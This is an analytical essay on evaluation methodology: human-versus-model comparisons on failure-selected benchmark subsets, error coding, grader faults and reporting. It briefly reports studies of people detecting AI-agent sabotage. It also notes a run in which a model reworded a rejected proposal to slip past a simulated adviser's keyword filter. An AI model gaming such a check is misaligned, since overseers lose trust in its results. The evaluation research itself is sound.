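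(78.6 − 71.4) / (100 − 71.4) = 0.25.

The researchers report 0.24.

If an evaluator had given people only the 87 questions that Gemini failed, people would have answered 54 (62%) correctly, and Gemini would have scored zero on the run used to select them. The evaluator would have seen a 62-point human lead, although people and Gemini are equally accurate on the full set. People's score would also have been 20 points lower than on all 500 questions.

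When two test takers have the same accuracy *a*, a simple formula connects these figures. Either one's accuracy on the questions that the other fails is

*a* × (1 − kappa).

If both have an accuracy of 82% and the kappa between them is 0.24, each would score 62% on the items the other gets wrong. That score would be 82%, their usual accuracy, if kappa were zero, and zero if kappa were 1.

The formula also shows that using a held-out model, one that took no part in choosing the questions, doesn't make the comparison fair. The kappa between models of similar accuracy was about 0.43, so a second model that also scores 82% on the full set would get about 47% of Gemini's failures right. People would appear 15 points better than that model, even though the two are equally accurate.

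Few of the human failures seem to come from defective items. People answered 99.4% of the questions correctly when the researchers gave them the right pages. The researchers had earlier reviewed the questions that no baseline model or person had answered correctly, and had replaced some or added accepted answers. These repairs removed failures that people and models shared, so they may have lowered kappa a little.

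The 500 questions are not a random sample either. The researchers reserved 100 places for questions that no model could solve at the time, and filled most of the rest with questions that separate strong models from weak ones. Gemini and people both scored 82%, so Gemini must have solved some of those 100, but neither score is an estimate for all 2,250 questions in the benchmark.

People and Gemini both succeeded on 360 questions, which account for 87% of each one's successes, so the researchers overstate the difference when they conclude that the two succeed on largely different questions. The two differ mainly in their failures, since both failed only 33 of the 140 questions that at least one of them failed.

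Arthur concludes nearly the opposite, that people and models tend to make similar errors, but the level of agreement is about the same. People got 82.5% of the items that DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly and 47.8% of those it missed. These figures and the overall human score imply that DeepSeek-R1 missed about 17 of the 160 items and that its kappa with an average participant is about 0.24. In both studies, people and the model fail the same items more often than chance would predict, but most of the items that either fails are failed by only one of them.

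To judge whether 0.24 is low, an evaluator would need to know how well two people agree. Individuals make careless mistakes on different items, which lowers kappa even if they find the same items hard. Averaging over many people removes much of this noise. After controlling for length, Arthur's correlation between the share of people and the share of models that answered each item correctly was 0.67.

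### Choosing the items that people fail

A mirror test scores models on the items that people failed. If the models outscore people on these items, selecting items that models failed probably caused at least part of the original gap between them.

In the document study, Gemini correctly answered 53 of the 86 questions that people failed, or 62%. People score zero on these questions because they were selected for people's failures. An evaluator who used only the 87 questions that Gemini failed would therefore conclude that people are much better than Gemini at searching documents, while using only the 86 would lead to the opposite conclusion. Many of the 86 were not especially hard for models in general, since at least 70% of the models solved 24 of them.

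*KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) makes possible a larger test of the reverse kind, in which models answer the items that people often fail. The benchmark contains mathematics problems from South Korea's national college entrance exam, and for 339 of them it gives the share of examinees who answered wrongly. Those shares are based on hundreds of thousands of examinees and don't depend on any model's answers.

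| Examinees who got the problem wrong | Problems | Models' average accuracy with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 0–50% | 148 | 83.0% |
| 51–75% | 113 | 69.7% |
| 76–100% | 78 | 58.6% |

The models averaged about 73% across all 339 problems, but about 14 points lower on the 78 that people found hardest. Selecting problems that people often fail therefore lowers model scores, just as selecting problems that models often fail lowers human scores. Human scores fall further than model scores on these 78 problems. Examinees got at most 24% of them right, so testing only on them would make the models appear more than 30 points ahead.

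The examinees answered many of the problems as multiple-choice questions, while the models had to answer without options. This difference doesn't seem to cause the pattern, because the models' scores also fell across the three groups on the 136 problems that never had options, from 85.1% to 78.1% to 58.9%.

The overlap seems to depend on how strong the model is. Park and colleagues fitted a line for each model to predict its error rate on a problem from the examinees' error rate. For Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model, the predicted error rate rises by 0.84 points for each one-point rise in the examinees' error rate. The slope is 0.14 for GPT-5.1 and 0.01 for Gemini 3 Pro.

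A model that makes very few errors will have a fairly flat line even if those errors fall mainly on problems that people find hard. GPT-5.1's slope of 0.14 means that its expected error rate is about 8 points higher on a problem that 90% of examinees miss than on one that 30% miss. That difference is larger than its overall error rate of 6.8%, so its errors may fall mainly on problems that people find hard.

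### Choosing items by the model's confidence

Evaluators can also choose items on which the model is unsure, without checking whether it was wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues did this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) to find out where human help would be most useful. They compared GPT-5-mini's answers with the majority answer of three people on each of 952 items from eight sources. From these, they selected 122 items on which the model had low confidence.

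| Items | People | GPT-5-mini | Model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 952 | 49.9% | 68.9% | 19.0 points |
| 122 with low model confidence | 35.2% | 37.7% | 2.5 points |

Taken alone, the second row would wrongly suggest that people and the model are about equally good. People also did worse than usual on the items that confuse the model, scoring almost 15 points lower.

Some of that fall comes from a change in the mix of items. From most sources, Xu and colleagues took the tenth of items on which the model was least confident, but they took a fifth from BIG-Bench, a collection of varied tasks on which people scored only 29.7%. If people and the model had kept their usual accuracy on each source, people would have scored about 45% on the new mix and the model about 67%. The rest of the fall, about 10 points for people and 29 for the model, comes from choosing low-confidence items within each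 source. The model's uncertainty therefore also predicts which items people find difficult, but less strongly than it predicts the model's own errors.

In the same data, the model was wrong on 31.1% of the items, and on 8.9% of all items the model was wrong and people were right. If both percentages are based on the same majority answers, kappa would be about 0.26, and people would have scored about 29% on a test made up only of the items the model failed.

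This makes it possible to compare three of the studies directly, using the kappas calculated above.

| Study | Model | People on all items | People on the model's failures | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur | DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 48% | 0.24 |
| *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* | Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 62% | 0.25 |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | 50% | 29% | 0.26 |

In each study, people score 21 to 31 points lower on the items the model fails than on the full set, so selection and human accuracy covary negatively. The similar kappas may be partly a coincidence, because the studies use different kinds of task, and Xu and colleagues combine three people's answers while the figure for Arthur's study describes a single participant.

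### AdvScore: how much harder items are for models

The studies so far compare people and models by counting right and wrong answers. In *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024) proposed AdvScore, a score for datasets that people write to fool models. It is positive if skilled people do better than skilled models and negative if they do worse.

AdvScore uses item response theory, but adds a discrimination *γ* for each item to the usual ability *θ* and difficulty *b*. The probability of a correct answer becomes

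1 / (1 + e^−*γ*(*θ* − *b*)).

When *γ* is high, a small difference in ability has a large effect on the chance of success. The calculation has four steps.

1. Average the abilities of the people who are above the human average, and do the same for the models.
2. Use the formula to predict how likely each of these two typical test takers is to answer the item. The margin *m* is the human probability minus the model probability.
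3. Divide *m* by 1 + *δ*, where *δ* measures how much the predicted probabilities vary among the most skilled people. This is meant to penalise ambiguous questions, such as "What is a capital of Georgia?", to which both Atlanta and Tbilisi are correct answers.
4. Multiply by 2 − e^−*γ*, which rewards items that separate strong test takers from weak ones.

A dataset's score is the average over its items. Sung and colleagues calculated this score for four datasets, using ten models up to GPT-4 and Llama 3.

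| Dataset | Average margin | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | −0.12 | −0.21 |

Two of the four datasets were therefore easier for the models than for people, although their creators had meant them to be harder for models. Bamboogle asks questions that require two facts, such as "What is the capital of the second-largest US state?" When Sung and colleagues recalculated the scores for each year from 2020 to 2024, adding newer models as they appeared, TrickMe's score fell sharply, while the scores for FM2 and Bamboogle had been negative since 2022. Current models are much stronger than the ones in this comparison, so even AdvQA's score may no longer be positive. A hard subset also becomes outdated as models improve, and people's answers to an old one may explain failures that models no longer make.

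AdvScore gives each item a single difficulty for both people and models, which limits its use for sorting individual items. If skilled people have a higher ability than skilled models, the formula predicts that they will do better on every item with a positive *γ*. The score can show which group is stronger on a dataset and which items reveal the gap, but it can't represent a dataset in which people find some items easier and models find others easier. The counts in *StateSight* and the document study are more informative about this pattern.

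The penalty for ambiguity is also small. The average deviation of a set of probabilities can't exceed 0.5, so dividing by 1 + *δ* removes at most a third of the margin. An item with a large margin would therefore keep most of its score even if its answer key were questionable.

### Which features separate shared and model-specific failures

People and models seem more likely to fail the same items when the difficulty lies in the reasoning. Arthur's stories require weighing two plausible explanations, and close alternatives can mislead both people and models. The exam problems require several steps of mathematics, and extra steps give both more chances to go wrong.

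Model-specific failures seem more common when an item depends on information that models obtain less reliably than people do. One example for GPT-4o was an item whose answer had no Wikipedia entry. In the document study, 43% of the model-specific failures were failures to find the right document. In some of the spatial puzzles in *StateSight*, people could work out the layout from the picture but the models could not.

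People have weaknesses too, such as lapses of attention. In the document study, 64% of the failures specific to people happened after they had found the right page. One person was asked which kinds of trousers a dress code banned and listed the ones it allowed. Long and tedious items may therefore produce many human failures that reveal little about what people can do.

People and models can fail on different items within the same kind of task. Xu and colleagues tested how well people and GPT-5-mini spot sabotage by AI agents. People noticed warning signs that resembled everyday fraud, while GPT-5-mini was better at noticing sabotage hidden in routine operations. People would look stronger or weaker than the model depending on which of these the subset contained.

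Whether a failure is shared also depends on which people are tested. The participants in that study were members of the public, who got 12.5% of the questions from Humanity's Last Exam right, compared with 19.3% for GPT-5-mini. Most of the model's failures on these questions would count as shared, but experts in the relevant subjects might answer many of those questions correctly.

Test conditions also affect how people and models compare. If the document study had allowed only one search, people would have scored about 50% and Gemini about 12%, and many more failures would have looked specific to the model. Park and colleagues describe a problem that 38% of examinees missed. GPT-OSS-120B solved it with little reasoning but got it wrong in all five attempts with more reasoning.

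The samples are large enough to show that people usually do worse on the items that models fail, but too small to estimate how much worse they would do on a new benchmark. The 62% in the document study is based on 87 questions, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 52% to 72%. In *StateSight*, both models missed 5 of the 19 puzzles that people found easy (26%, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 49%). Both intervals assume that the items are a random sample of similar ones, and neither accounts for differences between participants.

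The evidence about task features is weaker still, because most of it comes from one study per feature. The features also tend to occur together. For example, answers without a Wikipedia entry are probably more obscure and have more variant spellings, which makes them harder to grade. Sugiura and colleagues compared existing questions, so they could not separate these causes. Separating them would require people and models to answer pairs of items that differ in only one feature.

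## From a list of failed items to an explanation of the failure

When people pass an item that a model fails, the item is probably sound, but the evaluator still doesn't know why the model failed. To find out, evaluators look for *failure modes*, ways of going wrong that explain errors on several items, such as overlooking the word "not". They usually read the wrong answers, sort them by type, compare the failed items with ones the model passed, and then test the suspected cause on new items.

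### Sorting wrong answers into types

Researchers call this sorting *coding*. Someone reads a batch of wrong answers and drafts categories with written definitions. At least two people then apply the definitions independently. Comments from people who attempted the items help at the drafting stage. If several participants say they missed the word "except", coders can check the model's answers for the same mistake.

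Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, coded failures on questions that a model has to answer from passages of text, citing the passages it used. There were four main categories:

- **Localization:** the model cites almost none of the passages it needed.
- **Selection:** it cites some of them, but misses others or adds irrelevant ones.
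- **Integration:** it cites mostly the right passages but gets the answer wrong.
- **Conversion:** the cited passages support the right answer, but the model gives the wrong value, name or format.

A program assigned the labels by fixed rules. To check them, two people labelled 300 failed answers without seeing the program's labels or each other's. They agreed on 213 (71%). Given how often each person used each label, they would have agreed on about 30% by chance, so Cohen's kappa is 0.588. After blind adjudication of the 87 answers they disagreed on, the program's labels matched the final human labels on only 154 of the 300 (51%, kappa 0.355).

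| Label | Program | People (final) |
|---|---|---|
| Localization | 74 | 81 |
| Selection | 71 | 84 |
| Integration | 74 | 16 |
| Conversion | 81 | 110 |
| Unreadable format or ambiguous | 0 | 9 |

People used the integration label for only 16 answers, so by their standard at least 58 of the program's 74 integration labels were wrong. The definitions may partly explain this, because an answer that cites the right passages but gives the wrong value seems to fit both integration and conversion.

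Xia therefore uses the program's labels only to describe overall patterns, not to explain individual failures. But the labeling errors don't cancel out in the totals. By the program's labels, integration failures were as common as localization failures in the sample, while people found five times as many localization failures. An evaluator who relied on the program's counts might try to fix the wrong problem.

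Even deciding whether an answer is a failure can be difficult. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, used a program to label models' answers to risky requests as safe or unsafe. One author scored 200 of the answers without seeing the program's labels, and the two sets of labels matched on 80%. The author found about a fifth of the answers that the program had labelled as failures acceptable. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.598, hardly higher than for Xia's coders, because two scorers choosing between two labels will often agree by chance.

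High agreement between coders wouldn't show that they had found the cause of the failures. Two people can agree perfectly on which questions contain a negation even if negation has nothing to do with why models fail them.

### Comparing failed items with passed ones

Suppose a model fails 150 of 1,000 items, and 60 of the 150 (40%) contain a negation. Whether this suggests a failure mode depends on how many of the 850 passed items also contain one.

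| Passed items with a negation | Failure rate with a negation | Failure rate without |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (340 items) | 60 of 400, or 15% | 90 of 600, or 15% |
| 10% (85 items) | 60 of 145, or 41% | 90 of 855, or 11% |
| 70% (595 items) | 60 of 655, or 9% | 90 of 345, or 26% |

Suppose 40% of the 150 failed items contain a negation. If 40% of the passed items do too, negation makes no difference to the failure rate. If only 10% of the passed items do, the model fails negated items about four times as often as the others. If 70% do, the model is better at negated items. The failed items are the same in all three cases, so the evaluator can't find out which case applies by reading them more carefully.

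The comparison follows from Bayes' rule, which is easiest to write in odds:

odds of failure with the feature = overall odds of failure × (share of failed items with the feature / share of passed items with it).

The overall odds of failure are 150 to 850, or 0.18. In the second case, the ratio of shares is 40% / 10% = 4, so the odds of failure with a negation are 0.71, a failure rate of 41%.

The evaluator can code a random sample of the 850 passed items instead of all of them. If 10 of 100 sampled items contain a negation, a 95% interval for the true share runs from about 5.5% to 17%. The failure rate for negated items is then between 29% and 56%, well above the overall 15%. Coders should see the failed and passed items mixed together and unmarked, as the experts did in Ye and colleagues' audit. The evaluator should also compare participants' comments on failed and passed items. If people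 complain about confusing wording equally often on both, the wording is unlikely to explain the failures.

A real difference between negated questions and other questions may have another cause. The negated questions might be longer, or come mostly from one difficult topic. Evaluators who check many features will also find some differences by chance. If they test 20 features that have no effect, about one should be significant at the usual 5% level.

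### Inability and unreliability

An explanation such as "the model can't handle negation" assumes that the model fails these items consistently. Often it fails them only some of the time. If a model has a probability *p* of failing an item, the chance that the evaluator sees at least one failure in *N* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If each attempt has a 2% chance of failure, five attempts will produce at least one failure about 10% of the time, and 150 attempts will do so about 95% of the time.

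Broadwater and Broadwater measured this effect with 5,694 prompts and the model Qwen 2.5 7B. With five answers per prompt, 771 prompts produced at least one unsafe answer. In a separate run with 150 answers per prompt, 1,554 prompts did. The share of answers that were unsafe was nearly the same in both runs (7.50% and 7.54%). Of the 4,923 prompts with no unsafe answers in the five-answer run, 790 (16%) produced at least one in the longer run.

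The number of "failed items" therefore depends on how many times the evaluator runs the model on each item, and the passed items in a comparison will include some that the model occasionally fails. With several runs per item, the evaluator can compare average failure rates instead of sorting items into passed and failed.

Repeated attempts can also show that a model is able to solve an item it failed. In *Speed is Confidence* (Dillon, 2026), a small network trained only on Sudoku attempted very hard puzzles. Swapping two digits throughout a puzzle, such as 4 and 9, doesn't change its logic. When the network failed a puzzle, Dillon tried eight such relabellings, and the network solved at least one version of 89% of the failed puzzles. Dillon concludes that these failures don't reflect a limit on what the network can do.

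Solving one version in eight shows that the network can produce the solution, but it is a weak test. A network with an independent 25% chance of solving each version would solve at least one of the eight 90% of the time, and so would someone guessing at random on eight versions of a four-option multiple-choice question. A random guess is very unlikely to fill in a Sudoku grid correctly, so the result is meaningful for Sudoku, but evaluators shouldn't apply the same test to multiple-choice items. They should report the pass rate on each item, not just whether any attempt succeeded.

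The network solved no version of the other 11%. Dillon found that these puzzles had an average of 3.1 cells where only one digit could go, compared with 12.3 in solved puzzles. This suggests that the network struggles when a puzzle has few obvious starting points. Dillon also notes that the top row of the unsolved puzzles is often blank, but gives no figure for solved puzzles, so we cannot tell whether a blank row matters.

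Failing every attempt doesn't prove inability either. After eight failures in eight independent attempts, the chance of success on each attempt could still be as high as 31%, using a one-sided 95% bound. After 64 failures in 64 attempts, the same bound is about 5%.

People are also inconsistent, though participants in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* tended to repeat their errors when they retried the everyday reasoning problems they had got wrong. Accuracy on the first and second showings correlated at 0.60, so carelessness explains some of the errors but not most of the pattern.

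### Failures caused by the harness or the grader

A model may also fail because of the grader or the *harness*, the software that gives it tools and instructions. In *Act As a Real Researcher*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 82 tasks that a research intern might do and looked closely at three of them.

In one task, the agent proposes research directions to a simulated adviser and fails if two of its proposals belong to the same category. Claude Opus 4.7 failed with a harness called Hermes Agent and passed with a simpler one, Mini-SWE-Agent. In the successful run, it began by listing the adviser's categories.

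Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the harness. Their evidence is thin, because they ran each combination of model and harness once per task, and the model might have passed with Hermes Agent on another attempt. In the successful run, the model also read the adviser's keyword list and reworded a rejected idea to get it past the filter, so even the pass is weak evidence of a good memory. Across three models, average success rates with the three harnesses differed by only about three points. A harness can still matter a great deal on a particular task, but showing that it did requires several runs with each harness.

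The clearest grading error comes from a task in which a supervisor asks the agent to change an experimental result from 0.71 to 0.85. Kimi-K2.6 did not change the data and wrote that doing so would be scientific misconduct. It failed because the grader searched for phrases such as "cannot", "refuse" or "will not", and the response contained none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 also refused, and passed because it wrote "I will not edit the recorded value". A coder who saw only the list of failed tasks might have concluded that Kimi-K2.6 was willing to fabricate data.

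The remaining task asks for a diagnosis of a software fault. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the cause, and Wang and colleagues attribute its failure to a mismatch between the form of its answer and what the grader expected. But the task also required ruling out other explanations and proposing a fix, and the answer broke off before doing either. The grader was probably right to fail it, although stopping too early is a very different failure from being unable to diagnose the fault.

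To separate such cases, someone has to read the record of the run and find out which check failed. The tasks in this benchmark have about six checks each, and agents passed an average of 52% to 66% of the checks in the tasks they failed, so a failed task is often a near miss. Testing people can also help, because if people who sensibly refuse to falsify the data also fail the keyword check, the grader is at fault. People audit answer keys and tests to find the same kind of problem.

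### Changing one thing at a time

To separate negation from the features that tend to accompany it, evaluators can change one feature of an item and leave the rest alone.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* applies this method to people and 46 language models. In one problem, some soup is on the stove, Ali turns the stove on, and the solver has to say whether the soup gets warmer or colder. People and models nearly always choose the correct answer, "warmer". If the soup is on the table instead, the correct answer is "colder", but people and models often still choose "warmer". Only one word has changed, so the problem's length or topic can't explain the new errors.

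People did well when the researchers reversed the problem. When told that Ali turned on the stove and the soup got colder, they correctly inferred that the soup was on the table. They evidently have the knowledge the original question requires, so a simple inability doesn't explain why they failed it.

Changing details that should not affect the answer is also informative. When coffee was on the table, 79% of people correctly answered that it would get colder, but fewer than 1% did when it was stew. Models' accuracy also varied with such details, in a pattern that partly matched people's. On 96 problems of this kind, the correlation between people's accuracy and the answers of one model, Gemma 4 12B, was 0.40.

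An accuracy below 1% on a question with two options also raises doubts about the question. People may assume that anyone who turns on a stove near a stew is about to heat the stew, in which case "warmer" is a reasonable answer. Participants' written reasons could help settle this. If most participants write that the stew was on the stove, they misread or forgot a detail, but if they write that Ali must be about to cook it, they interpreted the story differently from its writers.

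Evaluators can also change the information that comes with an item. Xia gave models the same questions in four conditions and scored the answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the answer key. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B on artificial questions and on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages.

| What the model received | Artificial questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
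| The question alone | 0.008 | 0.301 |
| The full text | 0.526 | 0.689 |
| Passages picked by a search program | 0.993 | 0.558 |
| Only the passages it needed | 0.995 | 0.795 |

On the artificial questions, the model scored 0.995 when it had only the relevant passages, so it was able to do the reasoning. It scored 0.526 with the full text, which contained the same passages, and 0.008 with no text. The full text therefore gave only about half the improvement that the passages alone gave, (0.526 − 0.008) / (0.995 − 0.008) = 0.52, so the difficulty must come from the surrounding material. In a further test with texts of 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the relevant passages didn't help at all when they were in the first 80% of the text, but helped fully when they were in the last 10%.

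On HotpotQA, by contrast, the model did better with the full text than with the search program's selection, probably because the program often left out a passage the model needed. The same model therefore fails for different reasons on different benchmarks. The scores in the four conditions are much better evidence of this than the program's failure labels, but the scores describe groups of questions and can't show why the model missed any particular one.

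### Testing the explanation on new items

An explanation devised after reading 150 failures will usually fit those failures. To test it, the evaluator needs items that weren't used to come up with it. If negation raises the failure rate from 11% to 41%, 50 new items with a negation and 50 without should show a difference of about 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of 16 points. The evaluator has to keep all 100 items, including those the model passes, because the failures alone don't show how often the model fails with and without a negation.

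Broadwater and Broadwater tested failure patterns in this way, but to predict failures rather than explain them. They trained a program on the first five answers to some prompts and had it rank other prompts by how likely they were to fail. They kept prompts with the same underlying intent together in either the training or the test group, so the program couldn't succeed by recognising a reworded request. Among the test prompts that had produced no failures in five answers, 40.8% of the highest-ranked tenth failed in the longer run for Qwen, compared with 16.0% overall.

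A pattern can hold for one model and not for another. For Gemma 3n E4B, choosing the longest prompts found 1.64 times as many of these hidden failures as choosing prompts at random, but for Qwen it found only 0.82 times as many. An evaluator who studied only Gemma might have concluded that long prompts cause unsafe answers in general.

A method can also predict failures accurately without explaining them. For Qwen, ranking prompts by their similarity to others that had failed found 2.40 times as many failures as random selection, close to the trained program's 2.54 times. This shows that similar prompts tend to fail together, but not which of their shared features causes the failures.

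### When people's reasons are not the model's

People's explanations are a good source of ideas about why an item is hard, but the model may have failed it for another reason. Someone who struggled with a Sudoku puzzle might say that it had too few obvious starting points. This seems to fit the puzzles that Dillon's network never solved. But the network solved most of the puzzles it had failed after their digits were relabeled, which makes no logical difference. Few people would think of the choice of digits as a source of difficulty.

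The gap may widen as models improve. On the everyday reasoning problems in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, people averaged 71%, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%. These two models' errors resembled people's less closely, largely because the models avoided many common human mistakes. Some of the difficulty was still shared, since DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer reasoning on the problems people did worse on. But the reasons people make mistakes that a model rarely makes can't explain the model's own errors.

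Similar errors may have different causes. In models whose internals they could inspect, the researchers switched off components that respond to incidental content, such as whether an object is a painting or a mountain. This made the models' answers less like people's, and had a larger effect than switching off components that respond to relations such as "north of". This is good evidence that reacting to incidental content produces the human-like errors in those models. Nobody can run the same experiment on people, and the researchers couldn't run it on DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-5.2.

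Evaluators can treat a participant's explanation as a hypothesis and test it on both people and models. Suppose participants blame a double negative. The evaluator rewrites a set of items to remove it without changing their meaning, then gives the old and new versions to different people and to the model in several fresh runs. If both improve, the double negative made the items harder for both. If only the people improve, the double negative explains only their errors, and the evaluator still has to find out why the model fails.

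## How to describe a comparison of people and models on the same subset

Suppose evaluators run a screening model twice on a 1,000-item benchmark and select the 150 items it fails both times. They give those items to people, to the screening model in a fresh run, and to a held-out model. In this invented example, people score 62%, the screening model 21% and the held-out model 48%. The held-out model scores 84% on the full benchmark.

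### What the four scores support

| Sentence | Do the numbers support it? |
|---|---|
| "On 150 items that the screening model had failed twice, people scored 62% and a held-out model scored 48%." | Yes |
| "The screening model passed 21% of the selected items in a fresh run." | Yes |
| "The held-out model scored 84% on the full benchmark and 48% on the selected items." | Yes |
| "People score 62% on this benchmark." | No, because they answered only 15% of it |
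| "People beat models on this benchmark." | No, for the same reason |
| "The model's 84% exceeds the human 62%." | No, because the two scores cover different items |
| "People are 41 points better than the screening model." | Only on items chosen from that model's failures |

The results don't support the claim "People beat models on this benchmark", because people answered only 150 of its 1,000 items. They got 93 of the 150 right, and the held-out model got 72. But the model got 840 of the full 1,000 right, so it must have got 768 of the other 850, or about 90%. To beat its total, people would need at least 748 of those 850, or 88%. They might well manage that on everyday questions, but probably not on specialist science. Without further data, their score on the full benchmark could be anywhere from 9% to 94%.

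Writing "The model's 84% exceeds the human 62%" is the opposite mistake. The model's score includes 850 items that people never saw, most of which it answered correctly. On the 150 items that both answered, the model scored 14 points lower than people. The model's score is 36 points lower on the subset than on the full benchmark, and the human score might differ between the two by just as much.

A writer could therefore use the same data to claim that either people or models did better. The 14-point gap on shared items is the fairest comparison available, but it doesn't show that people are better overall at what the benchmark measures. The calculation for equal test-takers showed that people and a held-out model with the same accuracy on the full benchmark can score about 14 points apart on the items another model failed.

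### What a report must state

Readers can only check these distinctions if the evaluator explains where the scores came from. A report on a hard subset should state:

1. the selection rule, including how many runs it used;
2. the number of selected items and their share of the full benchmark;
3. the screening models, with exact versions and the dates of the runs;
4. whether each model's score comes from a fresh run or from the run used for selection;
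5. how many people took part, who they were, how the evaluators recruited them, and how many people answered each item;
6. how much time people had and used, which tools they could use, and what the evaluators paid them;
7. how the evaluators graded the answers, and any difference between the grading of people and of models.

The last three points have a precedent in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models. In it, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers who include a human baseline to give the number of participants and their qualifications. For full credit, developers must also describe how they recruited participants and disclose likely sources of bias, such as drawing every expert from one research group.

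The standard also includes reporting the human score and its uncertainty, the time allowed, and the resources available. Full credit requires reporting the incentives and how long people actually spent on a typical question. These details matter because rushed or poorly motivated people will set an artificially low baseline, which makes the model look more capable, and perhaps more dangerous, than it is.

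McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to disclose important differences between the human test and the AI test, such as having people answer only a random subset of the items. Choosing the subset by model failures is a much bigger difference, because a random subset gives an unbiased estimate. The first four points in the list therefore add to their advice what a hard subset requires.

For the invented result, a full description could fit in one paragraph:

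> We selected the 150 items (15% of the benchmark) that the screening model failed in both of two runs in October 2026. We recruited 30 graduates in the subject from two universities and paid them $30 an hour. Each person answered 25 items, so five people answered each item. They had up to ten minutes per item and no AI tools. Their answers were right 62% of the time. On the same items, with the same answer key, the screening model scored 21% in a new run and a model we had not used for selection scored 48%. We did not test people on the other 850 items.

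Writers are most likely to leave out the last sentence. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) set a good example in *Delegation Intelligence in Deep Search*, a paper about a benchmark for AI search agents. They had people audit 100 items that their automatic filters had accepted, and they say openly that the audit can reveal bad items the filters let through, but not how many good items the filters rejected.

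### The same items and the same grading

*EgoIntent* (Pan, Wong and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 3,014 short steps from first-person videos of everyday activities. Each clip stops just before the outcome, and the model has to identify what the person is trying to do, why, and what they will do next. The researchers tested three people and two models on the same 320 steps. People scored 70.7 out of 100, the best closed model 53.8 and the best open one 43.2. The researchers warn against comparing these figures with scores on the full benchmark.

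Ignoring the warning would do little harm here. The best model scored 55.1 on the full benchmark, only 1.3 points more than on the 320 steps, because the researchers chose the steps to cover all the scenes and videos rather than for difficulty. In the invented example, the same mistake would change the model's score by 36 points.

In *RAIL* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 24 people answered 640 of a listening benchmark's 5,306 items, with two to five people per item, and ranked seventh among 26 models. A ranking like this is sound if the models' scores come from the same 640 items. Scores from the full benchmark would reflect a different mix of tasks, because the subset has 20 items for each of 32 abilities, while the full benchmark has more items for some abilities than for others. For example, tests of processing efficiency make up 34% of the benchmark but 28% of the subset.

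Grading can matter as much as the choice of items. Jin and colleagues graded models' answers both by exact match with the key and by asking a language model whether the answer meant the same thing. On sound perception, the same answers from the model MERaLiON 2 scored 21.6% by exact match and 46.3% when graded by the language model. An evaluator who graded people leniently and the model strictly could therefore create a gap of about 25 points through grading alone.

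*FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about sensor data from industrial robots, could mislead readers in a similar way. One robotics expert answered 60 items and could use any tools except language models. On questions about the robot's current state, the expert scored 96.2% and the best model 71.2% on identical items, a gap of 25 points. But the main results for models subtract the credit that guessing would earn, and on that scale the best model scored 11.8% on questions of this type. Comparing the expert's uncorrected 96.2% with the model's corrected 11.8% would give a gap of 84 points.

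The benchmark also comes with 102 expert-verified solutions. The researchers state that this set is "not a scored human attempt" and gives no human accuracy. Although experts produced correct answers to all 102 items, it would be wrong to call the set a baseline of 100%, because a verified solution shows that an item has a defensible answer but doesn't measure how often an expert working alone would find it.

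### Items that people decline to answer

People sometimes say that an item has no answer, or that they can't tell. How the evaluator scores these responses can change the baseline considerably. Pan and colleagues gave zero to any question that a rater considered unanswerable.

| Question about the video | Rated answerable | Human score, with zeros | Average score when people answered |
|---|---|---|---|
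| What is the person trying to do? | 91.6% | 78.3 | 85 |
| Why? | 84.9% | 73.1 | 86 |
| What will they do next? | 70.8% | 60.8 | 86 |

The last column is the human score divided by the share of questions that people considered answerable. It is nearly constant, so people scored lower on the third question almost entirely because they declined to answer it more often.

Scoring a declined question as zero makes sense if the clip contains enough information to answer and the rater missed it. If it doesn't, a rater who says so gets no credit, while a model that guesses may get some. Dropping only the questions that people declined would bias the comparison in people's favor, because they could skip questions while the model had to answer all of them.

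Pan and colleagues define a second comparison that avoids both problems by scoring people and models on every step that at least two of the three raters considered answerable. Hard subsets tend to contain more defective items, so their evaluators have more reason to report both versions. If the people in the invented example had declined to answer a tenth of the items, their 62% would become 69% of the answers they gave, and readers would need to know which figure was reported.

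### Which human score to report

"The human score" can mean several things when more than one person answers each item. Suppose that every answer in the invented study has the same 62% chance of being right, whoever gives it and whatever the item. The same 750 answers then give these baselines:

| Human statistic | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Average answer | 62% |
| Majority of the five people on each item | 72% |
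| Best of the 30 people, on their own 25 items | about 82% |
| At least one of the five people is right | 99% |

The best person's lead here is luck, because all 30 people are equally skilled. With only 25 items each, someone will probably score well above their skill level by chance, and the best score rises as the evaluator tests more people. To learn what an excellent person can do, an evaluator should use one set of items to identify that person and another to measure their score.

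A majority vote usually removes careless mistakes, but it can also lower the score. Suppose each person has a 45% chance of getting each of 100 items right and a 96% chance on each of the other 50. The average is still 62%, but a majority of five would get only about 60%. A majority of a very large group would get 33%, because most of the group would be wrong on each of the 100 harder items. This could realistically happen on hard subsets, where many people may fall for the same trap.

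People's average score is the natural choice for comparing a model with a typical member of the group. A majority vote estimates how well several people could do by pooling their answers, and counting an item as correct if at least one person got it right mainly shows that the items are solvable. The evaluator should score the model the same way. If the human score uses the majority answer of five people, the majority answer of five model runs is a fairer comparison than a single run.

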